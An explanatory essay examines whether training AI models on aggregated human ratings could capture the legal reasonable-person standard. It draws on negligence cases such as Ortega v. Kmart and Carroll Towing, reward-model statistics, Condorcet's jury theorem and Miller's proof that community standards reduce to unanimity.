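# Can a reasonable-person standard be learned from aggregated human judgments?

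## What the reasonable-person standard is and what learning it would mean

The reasonable-person standard is a legal test that compares someone's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States apply it to careless accidents, contract formation and self-defence, among other things, and often leave the answer to a jury of ordinary people. Developers of AI systems also use ordinary people's judgments when they collect large numbers of human ratings and train models to produce what the raters prefer. The question is whether such training could teach a model the reasonable-person standard or only an average of the raters' answers.

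A spill in a shop is among the most ordinary cases the standard has to handle. Richard Ortega slipped on a puddle of milk beside the refrigerator while shopping at a Kmart in Torrance, California, and tore ligaments in his knee. Nobody could show how long the milk had been there. The former store manager testified that an employee usually walked the aisle every 15 to 30 minutes, but the store kept no written inspection records, and he conceded that the milk could have been there for two hours. A jury awarded Ortega $47,200, and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Ortega v. Kmart Corp* (2001).

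Ortega's claim was for negligence, the part of the law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A claimant has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. The reasonable-person standard is used to decide whether there was a breach. A shop owner owes customers the care that a reasonably prudent person would use in the same circumstances, but does not guarantee their safety. In a self-service grocery, that care can mean checking the floor more often than elsewhere. The judges declined to say how many minutes may pass between checks, because the right number varies with the circumstances. They left the jury to decide whether a careful owner would have found the milk in time. The California Supreme Court had taken the same approach in *Bridgman v. Safeway Stores* (1960), where it listed earlier cases about a spool of thread (no inspection for 20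 minutes), a banana (12, 15, or 30 minutes or more) and a pool of syrup (15 to 25 minutes). None of these figures became the limit, so a shopkeeper could not tell from them whether 20 minutes is soon enough.

Lawyers say that negligence law uses a standard rather than a rule. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, explains the difference with speed limits. "No faster than 65 miles per hour" is a rule because one fact settles whether the driver broke it, whereas "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard because someone has to examine the driving conditions and apply a general principle to them. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. Korobkin places the reasonable person "close to a pure standard" because no single fact automatically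 makes conduct negligent or clears it. Parts of a standard can become rules, though, as when one court holds that an apartment without heat is uninhabitable and later courts treat the point as settled.

*What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence* (Kelley and Wendt, 2002) reports that the judge and jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wanted juries to supply the experience of mankind about which conduct is dangerous. Once the judge had that information, Holmes thought, a specific rule should replace the jury. American practice did not follow his view. Kelley and Wendt count 48 state constitutions that protect jury trial in civil cases. The judge defines the standard and intervenes only when a verdict falls outside the range that a jury could reasonably reach. In most cases, that range includes both "negligent" and "not negligent". The jury disbands after its verdict, so the next jury may reach the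 opposite verdict on almost identical conduct.

Jurors get little help with the definition. Wisconsin's instruction, as reproduced in the open torts casebook chapter *Negligence* (CALI), equates ordinary care with the care that "a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances". Gilles (2001) observes in *On Determining Negligence* that this is typical, and that the jury then returns a general verdict with no explanation. The jury supplies lay judgment, meaning a judgment of reasonableness by someone without legal training, but the verdict records only a yes or no and a sum of money. Anyone who hoped to recover the standard from verdicts would have to do so without the jurors' reasons.

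### Where the reasonable person came from

The test dates back at least to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, decided in England in 1837. The defendant had built a hayrick near the boundary of his land, and over five weeks he was repeatedly warned that it might catch fire. He had insurance, and when someone advised him to take the rick down he said "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay, but it heated and burst into flames anyway, and the fire destroyed the plaintiff's cottages. His lawyers argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. They added that ordinary prudence was too uncertain a measure to be useful. Chief Justice Tindal replied that each person's own judgment would be the uncertain measure, making liability "as variable as the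 length of the foot of each individual". The jury should look instead for the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence". He was not worried about how jurors would apply this standard, because they had always applied it.

Nineteen years later, in *Blyth v Birmingham*, Baron Alderson defined negligence as a failure to do what a reasonable man would do, guided by the "considerations which ordinarily regulate the conduct of human affairs". Lawyers still quote this definition. Courts have often equated the reasonable man with the man on the Clapham omnibus, an imaginary passenger on a London bus who stands for the average member of the public. Gardner, in *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person*, traces the bus passenger to a 1903 case in which the judge credited the phrase to Lord Bowen without saying where Bowen had used it. Gardner thinks that treating the two figures as one hides an ambiguity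 in Alderson's word "ordinarily". It can mean "typically", so that the juror should ask how people usually behave, or "apart from this law", so that the juror should ask what would be justified if the legal rule did not exist.

Legal theorists divide along much the same line, and *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) sorts their positions into three views. On the statistical view, reasonableness depends on what people commonly do or accept. On the prescriptive view, it depends on what people ought to do. On the hybrid view, which Tobia defends partly with experiments on lay judgment, it depends on both what is common and what is good. In the milk example, the answer depends on how often shops walk their aisles under the statistical view, on how often they should under the prescriptive view, and on both under the hybrid view.

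### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to say how much care people ought to take came out of a sunken barge. The *Anna C* went down in the Hudson off Manhattan in January 1944, after her tier of barges broke loose and a tanker's propeller holed her. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call for help. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand went through a century of decisions on absent bargees, found no general rule in them, and explained why there could be none. The care an owner owes, he wrote, is a function of three variables: the probability P that the vessel will break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

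B < P × L.

In the milk aisle case, L is the $47,200 that the jury awarded Ortega; the other figures here are invented. Suppose that without extra floor checks there is a 5 percent chance of a fall like Ortega's in a year, and that the checks would prevent it. Then P × L is 0.05 × $47,200, or $2,360. If the checks cost $2,000 a year, the shop must make them. If the chance of a fall is only 4 percent, P × L drops to $1,888 and the shop may skip them. The answer therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point, which no shopkeeper could measure.

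Hand wrote in a later opinion, from 1949, which Gilles quotes, that the burden of care was the only one of the three factors open to measurement, and often not even that. Gilles shows that even perfect measurement would leave the hard part, which is deciding how much a harm should count. He imagines a surgeon who could have ordered $1,000 worth of tests and so avoided a 1 percent chance that the patient would lose the use of a leg. The formula requires the tests if that loss counts for more than $100,000, but people who accept the formula can still disagree about whether it does. Gilles lists several ways to decide, among them what people would pay to avoid the harm, what would maximise welfare, and what free and equal people could accept as fair terms.

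The formula also has less official standing than its fame suggests. The American Law Institute's current summary of tort law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, names likelihood, severity and burden as the primary factors in judging reasonable care, but it does not endorse the inequality (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025, *The Nature of Reasonableness*). Appellate judges commonly reason in cost-benefit terms, but trial judges seldom instruct jurors in those terms. Verdicts therefore don't record Hand calculations, and a model trained on them would have to infer whatever weighing the jurors did.

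### How human ratings train a model

A rater is a person whose judgments developers or researchers collect to train or test a model, and the rater pool is all the raters whose judgments they combine. To teach a model about reasonableness, a developer might give raters vignettes (short written cases) such as the one about the milk, together with possible answers. Sometimes raters score each answer, say from 1 to 7, but more often they pick the better of two. The developer then fits a reward model to the results. This second model, usually a neural network, takes an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how well raters would like it. The developer uses those numbers to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. The reward model can score any text, including answers to cases that no rater saw.

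For comparisons, the usual link between the raters' choices and the numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x) for the score of answer x. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers x to y as

P(rater prefers x to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Suppose a shopkeeper asks how often to check the milk aisle, and 73 of 100 raters prefer "every 15 minutes" to "once an hour". If this were the only comparison, the fitted scores would differ by about 1. With thousands of comparisons, a computer adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

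The formula has one r, so it assumes one scale for all raters. When raters choose differently, the fitted model treats the difference as chance variation around shared scores, even if the raters form two camps with opposite opinions. The formula also doesn't fix the zero point of the scale. It uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves each prediction the same. From comparisons of inspection schedules, a model can therefore learn that inspecting every 15 minutes is more careful than every 30, and every 30 more careful than every 60, but not where negligence begins. To provide that cut-off, raters have to judge whether a schedule is negligent.

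Raters also have to know what they are judging. Gardner imagines a juror who must decide whether a reasonable person would have believed what the defendant believed. She could ask whether the belief was justified, whether an average person would have held it, or whether average people would regard it as justified. Raters face the same choice. The same person may give three different answers to "Was 40 minutes too long?", "Do most shops leave it that long?" and "Would most people call that too long?" If the instructions were vague, no one can tell from the ratings which question the person was answering.

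A rater pool also differs from a jury in how it reaches a single judgment. Jurors hear the same evidence and deliberate before they return one verdict. Raters usually work alone, and their judgments are combined into one by an aggregation rule, such as the mean, the median, majority or unanimity. Usually someone other than the raters chooses that rule.

### Three things that learning could mean

On the least demanding definition, a model has learned the reasonable-person standard if it predicts the typical human judgment. Suppose 100 raters read about a shop that left its milk aisle unchecked for 40 minutes before a customer fell, and 60 call the shop negligent. A model that has learned the standard in this sense also answers "negligent", and it gives the majority's answer on vignettes it has not seen. A researcher can test this by holding some vignettes back during training and counting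 how often the model agrees with the majority.

Predicting the spread of judgments is harder, because a split of 51 to 49 and a split of 99 to 1 have the same majority. A model that had learned the spread would predict that about 60 percent of raters say "negligent", and would be about as accurate on other vignettes. Lawyers could use such a forecast. A judge who reviews a verdict asks whether a jury could reasonably have reached it, and an even split among raters is some evidence that juries could go either way, though a common view can still be unreasonable.

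The third possibility is that the model acquires a standard by which the raters can be wrong. Courts sometimes judge a whole community's practice to be unreasonable. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand discussed an 1843 decision about a schooner that broke adrift in a gale in Provincetown Harbor and ran down another ship. Her owners had left nobody aboard, as was the custom in that harbor, but the judge still held them liable. A model trained to predict the judgments of Provincetown's shipowners would have excused them. Hand did think custom could be relevant, though. He left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and suggested that custom might properly settle that question.

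How much this third kind of learning matters depends on one's view of reasonableness. Someone with a strict statistical view can say that a model has nothing left to learn once it predicts what people commonly do or accept, while a defender of the prescriptive view will say that such a model only measures opinion. But even the statistical theorist has a reason to care about more than past answers, because circumstances change. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap enough the next. After the price fell, a model that had only stored the raters' typical answer would still classify leaving the device out as reasonable, whereas a model that had learned the weighing behind that answer would not. A researcher could test for this difference by changing only the device's price in a vignette.

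### Coherent standard or artifact of averaging

A standard is coherent if it treats like cases alike, its judgments are logically consistent, and it can show that some of the judgments it was learned from were mistaken. If a researcher changes only the customer's name, the model's verdict on the milk should not change. If the model judges that 40 minutes without a check was too long, it should judge the same of 60 minutes in the same shop on the same afternoon, and if it finds duty, breach, causation and damage, it should also find the shop liable. The requirement about mistakes is the most informative and the hardest to check. When the model disagrees with its raters, its verdict should follow from other judgments the same raters made, and raters who are shown the conflict should tend to give up the judgment the model rejected. If they keep it and give up the others, the model is probably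 wrong.

An artifact of averaging is a collective judgment that comes from the aggregation rule, the rater pool or the options shown, rather than from a view the raters share. Such a judgment changes when the procedure changes, even if the case stays the same. Suppose 51 raters say that a shop should check its milk aisle every 15 minutes, and 49 say every hour. The median is 15 minutes, but it jumps to an hour if two raters switch from 15 minutes to an hour. The mean is about 37 minutes, which no rater proposed. Drawing new raters from the same town, or adding "every 30 minutes" to the options, might also change the result. If the answer hardly moves under any of these changes, it probably reflects something the raters have in common.

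A view that all the raters share may still be a prejudice. Gardner cites the legal scholar Mayo Moran, who found that courts often excused boys who had knowingly played in dangerous places, on the ground that they had reasonably yielded to temptation, but routinely rejected the claims of girls whose play looked far less dangerous. If every rater in a pool shared that double standard, the mean, the median and a unanimous vote would all reproduce it. The resulting standard would treat like cases differently, even though averaging was not the cause.

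## The view that lay judgments make the standard and can be learned

If conduct is reasonable because people in a community accept it, then ordinary people's judgments together make the standard, much as speakers together make the meaning of a word. Those judgments would be more than evidence of the standard, so a developer who collected enough of them would have the standard itself. The remaining problem would be the practical one of training a model on them.

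Lawyers who lean toward this view can cite Holmes, who wrote in *The Common Law* (1881; excerpted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*) that people who live together need "a certain average of conduct". He gave the example of a man born hasty and awkward who keeps having accidents. Heaven may make allowances for him, but his slips trouble his neighbors as much as guilty neglect would, so they require him to meet their standard.

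Scholars disagree about whether Holmes meant a plain average. He was contrasting a common level of care with each person's own best, as Tindal had done in *Vaughan*, and a common level need not be the mean of what people do. Tilley, in *Tort Law Inside Out* (2017), reads him as deriving the standard from social need. One of his later opinions also suggests that he did not mean an average. In *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), about a brakeman who fell from an icy freight car, Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that usual practice may be evidence of what ought to be done but does not settle it. He also hoped that fixed rules would replace juries, which would be odd if he thought that jury verdicts make the standard.

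The view is stronger if it relies on people's judgments of conduct rather than on their actual conduct. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that the average person may occasionally text while driving, although a reasonable person would not. A model trained on drivers' behavior would learn that texting is normal, while one trained on what the same drivers say about others who text would probably learn that it is careless. Someone who holds this view can therefore agree that common conduct is sometimes negligent, as long as people generally condemn it.

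### Community norms and folk law

Tilley finds support for this version in the wording of tort law. She searched the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's earlier summary of the case law, for terms that belong to rival theories. "Community" appeared 47 times, "utility" and "efficiency" together 37 times, and "morality" and "justice" together 27 times. The counts are weak evidence because "community" is a more common word than "efficiency", as Tilley concedes, and because the three groups are almost level in the later *Restatement* volume on physical and emotional harm, at 20, 20 and 23.

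The passages themselves are better evidence. One describes negligence as a departure from the conduct "demanded by the community". Under another, liability for outrageous behavior depends on whether an average member of the community would exclaim "Outrageous!" on hearing of it, a test that is close to a survey question. Tilley concludes that words like "reasonable" are placeholders that judges and juries fill with the norms of the community at the time.

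She also thinks there is more than one community to consult. Close-knit local groups tend to supply moral norms, while the national community, whose members share fewer values, tends to supply norms of efficiency. She argues that American courts have moved between the two for decades without saying so. A developer who accepted this would have to decide which community a dispute belonged to before recruiting raters.

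In *Folk Tort Law*, Geistfeld (2020) explains how a standard could be coherent even though jurors' verdicts vary so much. He regards reasonable care as largely folk law, meaning that its content comes from how jurors, as laypeople, understand the obligation. He argues that jurors must share a higher-level norm for evaluating more specific ones if that content is to be definite enough to guide anyone, and he proposes reciprocity as that norm. Under reciprocity, a shopkeeper who expects other shops to mop up spills when he is the customer owes his own customers the same.

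A shared norm of this kind would make the standard much easier to learn. The model would not need examples of every kind of floor and spill, because it could work out new cases from the norm, and it could identify a juror who had misapplied it. But Geistfeld claims only that the idea is plausible. His evidence comes from research on how people punish those who break social norms, and he notes that studies of juries have assumed a shared norm without identifying one. He also treats the question of why the law should enforce what jurors happen to believe as a separate one.

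### Fair notice and democratic legitimacy

It looks unfair to judge people by a standard that gets its content only after they act, since they arguably deserve to know it beforehand. *Juror Norms and the Reasonable Person Standard* (Hetcher, 2012) opens with a quotation that concedes the point but defends holding people to such a standard as fair because they should already have inherited it. For example, a shopkeeper who grew up among his customers knows roughly what they expect of a shop without asking a lawyer.

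Rane takes the small number of disputes that reach court as a sign that this mutual understanding usually works. This is weak evidence, since people also drop disputes because lawsuits are expensive. People also have notice of what the standard requires only where their community agrees on it. Everyone agrees that the shopkeeper must mop up milk he has seen, but if his neighbors disagree about whether to check the aisle every 15 minutes or every hour, he can't learn which is required by growing up among them.

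The other answer appeals to democracy. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, argues that people are more likely to trust a law they understand, and that the public can keep a check on the legal system only if it understands what the system demands. A jury gives citizens a direct part in that check. Solomon (2014), in *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice*, questions the usual case for the civil jury as a way of deciding disputes, having already found the case for it as a political institution inadequate. Raters have an even weaker democratic claim than jurors, because a court summons jurors from the public while a company hires its raters. The argument from notice applies more easily to models, since it requires only that the model's judgments match what people expect.

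### The standard as a target for AI

Rane proposes that AI researchers adopt the reasonable-person standard as an explicit goal. Models increasingly do work that humans used to do, and the law already holds humans doing that work largely to a standard of reasonableness. People should be able to expect at least as much of a model. Rane separates reasonableness from intelligence and wants researchers to study the kinds of mistakes a model makes as well as the number, because people can anticipate and work around reasonable mistakes.

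Several of Rane's legal examples concern excuses. The court in *Vaughan* did not excuse the defendant for poor judgment, and by the same reasoning developers should not escape blame by pointing out that everyone knows models are erratic. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for false information that its chatbot had generated. According to Rane, the airline was bound by what customers could reasonably take the chatbot's words to mean, regardless of what happened inside the software.

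Rane is hopeful that a model can learn the standard, but discusses the question only briefly and offers no training method. Rane treats a juror's upbringing and experience as a kind of training data and suggests that models may already have the building blocks for a human-like understanding of reasonableness, though researchers will not know unless they test for it. Rane also warns against reducing the standard to a number. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a Nevada trial judge told jurors that proof beyond reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed because it considered the concept inherently qualitative. A reward model assigns a number to each answer, so a developer who followed Rane's advice would also have to examine closely how the trained model behaves in particular cases.

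Rane also expects the standard to vary between places. A model built in an American laboratory to detect poachers from drone footage might flag an African farmer who was shooting a predator to protect his livestock. Raters who live near the laboratory would probably make the same mistake, so their ratings would not correct it.

### Arbel's dictionary of reasonableness

Arbel proposes a narrower use for models and introduces it with *Leonard v. PepsiCo*. A television commercial had offered prizes for Pepsi points and jokingly included a Harrier fighter jet. A viewer sued for the jet, and Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the case, ruling that no reasonable person would have understood the commercial as an offer. Arbel asks how a judge alone in her chambers could know what the teenagers Pepsi was targeting had understood, though he doesn't say she was wrong.

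Arbel suggests that a judge in her position ask a language model to answer as members of the target audience, in many separate sessions, and treat the results much as courts treat a dictionary. She could still rule against the common understanding, but she would have to defend the ruling as a choice about what the law should require and could no longer present it as a report of what people think. Arbel supports the idea with experiments in which models reproduced several known patterns of lay judgment. He also stresses the price of the alternatives. A federal survey costs $65,000 by one estimate, and when the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey that was a quarter of a century old.

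The model's authority depends on the legal question. When the test is whether an advertisement would mislead ordinary consumers, Arbel says, the legal question is the empirical one. He classes negligence as a hybrid, in which the model shows only what people commonly think and judges or jurors decide what ought to be done. *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz 2017) goes further for contracts, proposing to survey a representative sample and let the majority's reading settle the dispute.

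Legal scholars have argued, though, that judges often choose a dictionary definition that confirms what they already believed, and a judge could choose among models and prompts in the same way. Arbel proposes making courts disclose the model, the prompt and the simulated audience, so that both sides can challenge them and run alternatives. Disclosure would expose a judge who had picked a convenient prompt, but it would not help much if the public had no settled view.

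### How well judges guess lay views

A judge who knew what ordinary people thought would not need such a dictionary. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) tested whether judges do know, using two insurance disputes of a kind that had divided the courts. In one, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the other, blasting for a ski lodge damaged a house a quarter of a mile away, and the question was whether "earth movement" had caused it. They recruited 120 laypeople from a concession-stand line in a park and 64 judges at a conference. Each participant answered one question and then estimated how many people out of 100 would agree.

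| Answer | Laypeople who gave it | Judges who gave it | Lay agreement those judges expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 45% | 12% | 74% |
| Pollution: no | 42% | 61% | 50% |
| Pollution: can't decide | 13% | 27% | 43% |
| Earth movement: yes | 40% | 23% | 72% |
| Earth movement: no | 40% | 71% | 61% |
| Earth movement: can't decide | 20% | 6% | 17% |

On average, the judges overestimated lay agreement with their own answers by 16.9 percentage points in the pollution case and 21.8 in the earth-movement case. Psychologists call this false consensus bias, the tendency to think that one's own view is the common one. Laypeople showed the same bias, overestimating agreement among themselves by 19.4 and 23.5 points. The judges guessed the public's views about as badly as the public did, which is a good reason to count opinions instead of guessing them but gives less support to the complaint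 that judges are unusually out of touch.

The same figures are a problem for anyone who wants to learn the standard from lay judgments. In the pollution case, 27 laypeople said yes, 25 said no and 8 could not decide. In the other case, the split was 24, 24 and 12. Neither question had a majority answer. Even with a dictionary entry that accurately recorded this division, the judge would still have to choose between yes and no.

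Solan and colleagues chose these cases because they were hard. They expect little disagreement over typical ones, such as whether a mudslide is earth movement. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) asked 1,380 people about 25 insurance terms, each in a contested version and in versions meant to be clear. On the contested versions, people overestimated agreement by about 15 points. When the researchers thought the policy plainly covered the claim, 89 percent of answers agreed with them, but when they thought it plainly did not, only 72 percent did. The researchers acknowledged some false consensus bias of their own. Lay judgments are thus a fairly firm guide in ordinary cases but a much weaker one in the disputed cases that people take to court.

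### Condorcet's jury theorem

Pooling could still help with hard cases if each person's judgment were an unreliable guess at a right answer. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out how in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that each rater independently picks the right one with probability p. For an odd number n of raters, the probability that the majority is right is

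P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of raters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. Take three raters and p = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, a little more often than one rater alone. With 11 raters the figure is about 75 percent, and with 101 it is about 98 percent. If p is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the pool grows.

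By the same arithmetic, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right when p is below one half. If each rater is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right only about 25 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 2 percent. Lay raters could easily fall below one half on a technical question where the obvious answer is wrong, and a developer who hired more of them would make the result worse.

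Aggregation does not remove errors that raters share, even when the average rater is better than chance. Suppose that raters have the double standard that Moran found in cases about children's play, and that one case in five involves a girl. They judge each of those cases correctly with probability 0.2 and every other case with probability 0.7, so each rater is right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote of 101 raters will be right about 80 percent of the time, because it will get nearly all of the other cases right and nearly all of the girls' cases wrong. Adding another thousand raters will not raise that figure, because they will tend to make the same mistake in the girls' cases.

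The theorem also requires a right answer that the vote does not create. Whether the milk had been on the floor for more than half an hour has such an answer. So do the questions in Arbel's example of the wisdom of crowds, a forecasting contest with 3,300 entrants in which the pooled prediction ranked at the 95th percentile. The organizers could score everyone because the predicted events either happened or did not, but no later event shows whether 40 minutes between floor checks was too long.

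Someone who thinks that the majority view is the standard can use Condorcet's arithmetic, but only as a guide to sampling. On that view, a rater is right when they agree with most of the community, so p is the share of the community that holds the majority view, which is above one half by definition. The 98 percent figure then means that in a community split 60 to 40, a random sample of 101 people will almost always have the same majority as the community. With a split of 51 to 49, a sample of that size would match the community's majority only about 58 percent of the time, and reaching 98 percent would take roughly 10,500 raters. A developer could use these figures to decide how many raters to hire, but not as evidence that the majority view is correct in any other sense.

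Geistfeld's version allows a more ambitious use of pooled judgments. If a community shares a norm of reciprocity, its members can still misapply it in a particular case, just as fluent speakers sometimes misuse a word. Their judgments would then be fallible evidence of a norm they had made together, and pooling them could cancel out individual errors. But to know that the raters were better than chance, a researcher would have to identify the norm by some means other than counting their votes. The legal scholars Alan Miller and Ronen Perry go further and deny that any method of combining people's judgments could define what is reasonable.

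## The view that no aggregate of judgments can define the standard

Courts refused to treat common practice as the measure of care long before Miller and Perry wrote. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one line equipped its tugs with radios, and the rest left the matter to their crews. Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs at fault, because an adequate set cost little and protected the tows. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that common prudence is "never its measure", since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and so courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

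Hand was rejecting tug owners' practice as the standard, whereas ratings can record what people think owners ought to do, so his argument is less damaging to a model trained on ratings than it may seem. But opinion can lag just as practice can. If nearly everyone in 1928 had thought a radio unnecessary, the tug owners would have met a standard learned from their ratings, and Hand's remark that courts have the last word would have applied to those opinions too.

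The UK Supreme Court went further in *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency* (2014), which Tobia cites as a modern rejection of the statistical view. A company that had lost a public contract complained that the bidding criteria were unclear, and the test was how a reasonably well-informed and diligent bidder would have understood them. Lord Reed compared this bidder to the reasonable man on the Clapham omnibus. Both are legal fictions, he wrote, so it would be a mistake to call real passengers to testify about what they would have done or foreseen. Their testimony would be irrelevant even if they were proved to be reasonable people, because evidence can inform the court about the circumstances but cannot establish what the legal standard requires in them. On this reasoning, a judge in a negligence case should not admit the judgments of real people or of Arbel's simulated public as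 evidence of what is reasonable.

Lord Reed's approach suits Britain, where judges sitting without juries decide nearly all negligence cases. American courts use ordinary people as jurors. Holmes, in a passage that Tobia reprints, thought that jurors should put their own idiosyncrasies aside and "represent the feeling of the community". On that view, the community's feeling seems to be what a juror is supposed to find.

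Tobia also quotes two American critics of the average. The criminal-law scholar Peter Westen writes that average is "not the same as right or appropriate", since average people have been known to behave very differently from how their polity believes they should, and must answer for it. Taken literally, though, this makes the polity's beliefs the standard, and a survey can collect those. Justice Breyer mocked the average in his dissent in *Yarborough v. Alvarado* (2004), which considered whether a reasonable person in the position of a seventeen-year-old under police questioning would have felt free to leave. He wrote that a court need not pretend the boy was the statistically average person, "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree". This is a good reason not to average people's characteristics, but it is no objection to a survey that asks raters how a seventeen-year-old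 would have understood the situation.

Some courts have defined reasonable care by people's opinions rather than their habits. In a 1931 passage that Miller (2025) quotes in *The Limits of Tolerance*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied the standards that guide "the great mass of mankind" in judging whether conduct is proper. The examples of the tugs and the omnibus don't show why this should be impossible. Rejecting such a definition on logical grounds requires an argument against pooling judgments as such.

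### Miller and Perry's argument

Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, contrast normative definitions of reasonableness with positive ones. A normative definition starts from an ethical commitment, such as maximizing welfare, securing equal freedom or an ethic of care. A positive definition starts from observations of what people do or think, so every version of the statistical view is a positive definition. Miller and Perry conclude that only normative definitions are "logically acceptable". They do not choose among the normative definitions, and they admit that all of them raise practical problems, which they call partially surmountable.

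*Good Faith Performance* makes the same kind of argument about contract law, roughly as follows. A standard drawn from the community has to come from its members' perceptions. Members disagree, so someone has to choose a rule for aggregating their views. The law restricts that choice. For instance, it should not count one citizen's opinion more than another's. If no workable rule satisfies all the restrictions, there is no such thing as what the community considers reasonable, however much data anyone collects.

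A normative definition avoids this difficulty because it does not build the standard out of opinions. Twelve jurors applying such a definition may still disagree, but the correct answer does not depend on their votes. If their majority votes contradicted each other, some jurors must have made mistakes, but the standard could still be consistent.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein had earlier asked whether the "reasonable man" could be derived from the views of actual people. According to Miller's *The "Reasonable Man" and Other Legal Standards*, Rubinstein proved that any method with all of several desirable properties is dictatorial, meaning that the same person's opinion always prevails, whatever everyone else thinks.

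A related theorem in Kasher and Rubinstein's *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997) shows how the problem arises. It concerns people who must decide which of them belong to a group, when all agree that at least one person belongs and at least one does not. Suppose there are three people. The first says that 1 and 2 belong, the second says 1 and 3, and the third says 2 and 3. Each person gets two of the three votes, so majority rule admits everyone, which all three had ruled out. Kasher and Rubinstein report that only a dictatorship avoids such results if the method must also respect unanimous opinions about a person and decide each person's membership only from opinions about that person.

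Miller started from a different understanding of the reasonable man and arrived at what he calls the union rule. The rule takes the union of the sets of acts that each person considers reasonable, so an act is reasonable if anyone thinks so. Miller describes this as the most inclusive view of reasonableness that respects unanimous opinion. A jury that followed the rule could find a defendant negligent only if all the jurors agreed.

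### Miller's theorem

Miller's *Community Standards* (2013) gives the full argument for unanimity. It is about obscenity, which American courts judge by "contemporary community standards", but Miller and Perry used the same model for negligence, and "acts" can replace "works" throughout the argument.

Suppose n raters judge a list of possible acts. Rater i condemns a set of acts Sᵢ and permits the rest. An aggregation rule f takes the raters' sets and returns one set, f(S₁, …, Sₙ), of acts that the community forbids. Raters may hold any combination of opinions, except that neither a rater nor the community may condemn every act. Miller thinks that anyone reasonable must accept that some act is permissible. Nobody has to condemn anything, which is why unanimity can work in his model but not in Kasher and Rubinstein's.

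He then asks for four properties:

- **Homogeneity:** if all the raters condemn exactly the same acts, the community forbids exactly those acts.
- **Responsiveness:** if raters become more permissive and none becomes stricter, the community does not forbid anything new. Without this, a shopkeeper could lose his case because his neighbors had grown more tolerant.
- **Anonymity:** exchanging the raters' names changes nothing, so every opinion counts equally.
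- **Neutrality:** if two acts trade places in every rater's judgments, they trade places in the result. The rule cannot favor an act because of what the act is.

Majority rule has all four properties but can break the restriction. Suppose there are nine acts and three raters, each of whom permits a different three.

| Rater | Permits | Condemns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
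| C | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Two of the three raters condemn each act, so majority rule forbids all nine. Any rule that satisfies anonymity and neutrality must treat the nine acts alike, because each act has one supporter and each supporter permits three acts. Since the rule may not forbid every act, it must permit them all, even though two-thirds of the raters condemn each one.

Raising the threshold for agreement does not help. If 100 raters judge 10,000 acts, and each permits 100 acts that no other rater permits, then 99 raters oppose every act. A rule that forbids an act only when 99 percent of raters oppose it would still forbid all 10,000.

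Miller proves that the same thing happens in less tidy cases. If every rater permits at least n acts, any rule that meets his conditions gives

f(S₁, …, Sₙ) = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

The right-hand side is the set of acts that all the raters condemn, so the community forbids an act only when everyone does.

The proof begins with the acts that all raters condemn. If every rater condemned only those acts, the community would forbid exactly those acts, by homogeneity. The actual raters are at least as strict, so by responsiveness the community still forbids those acts.

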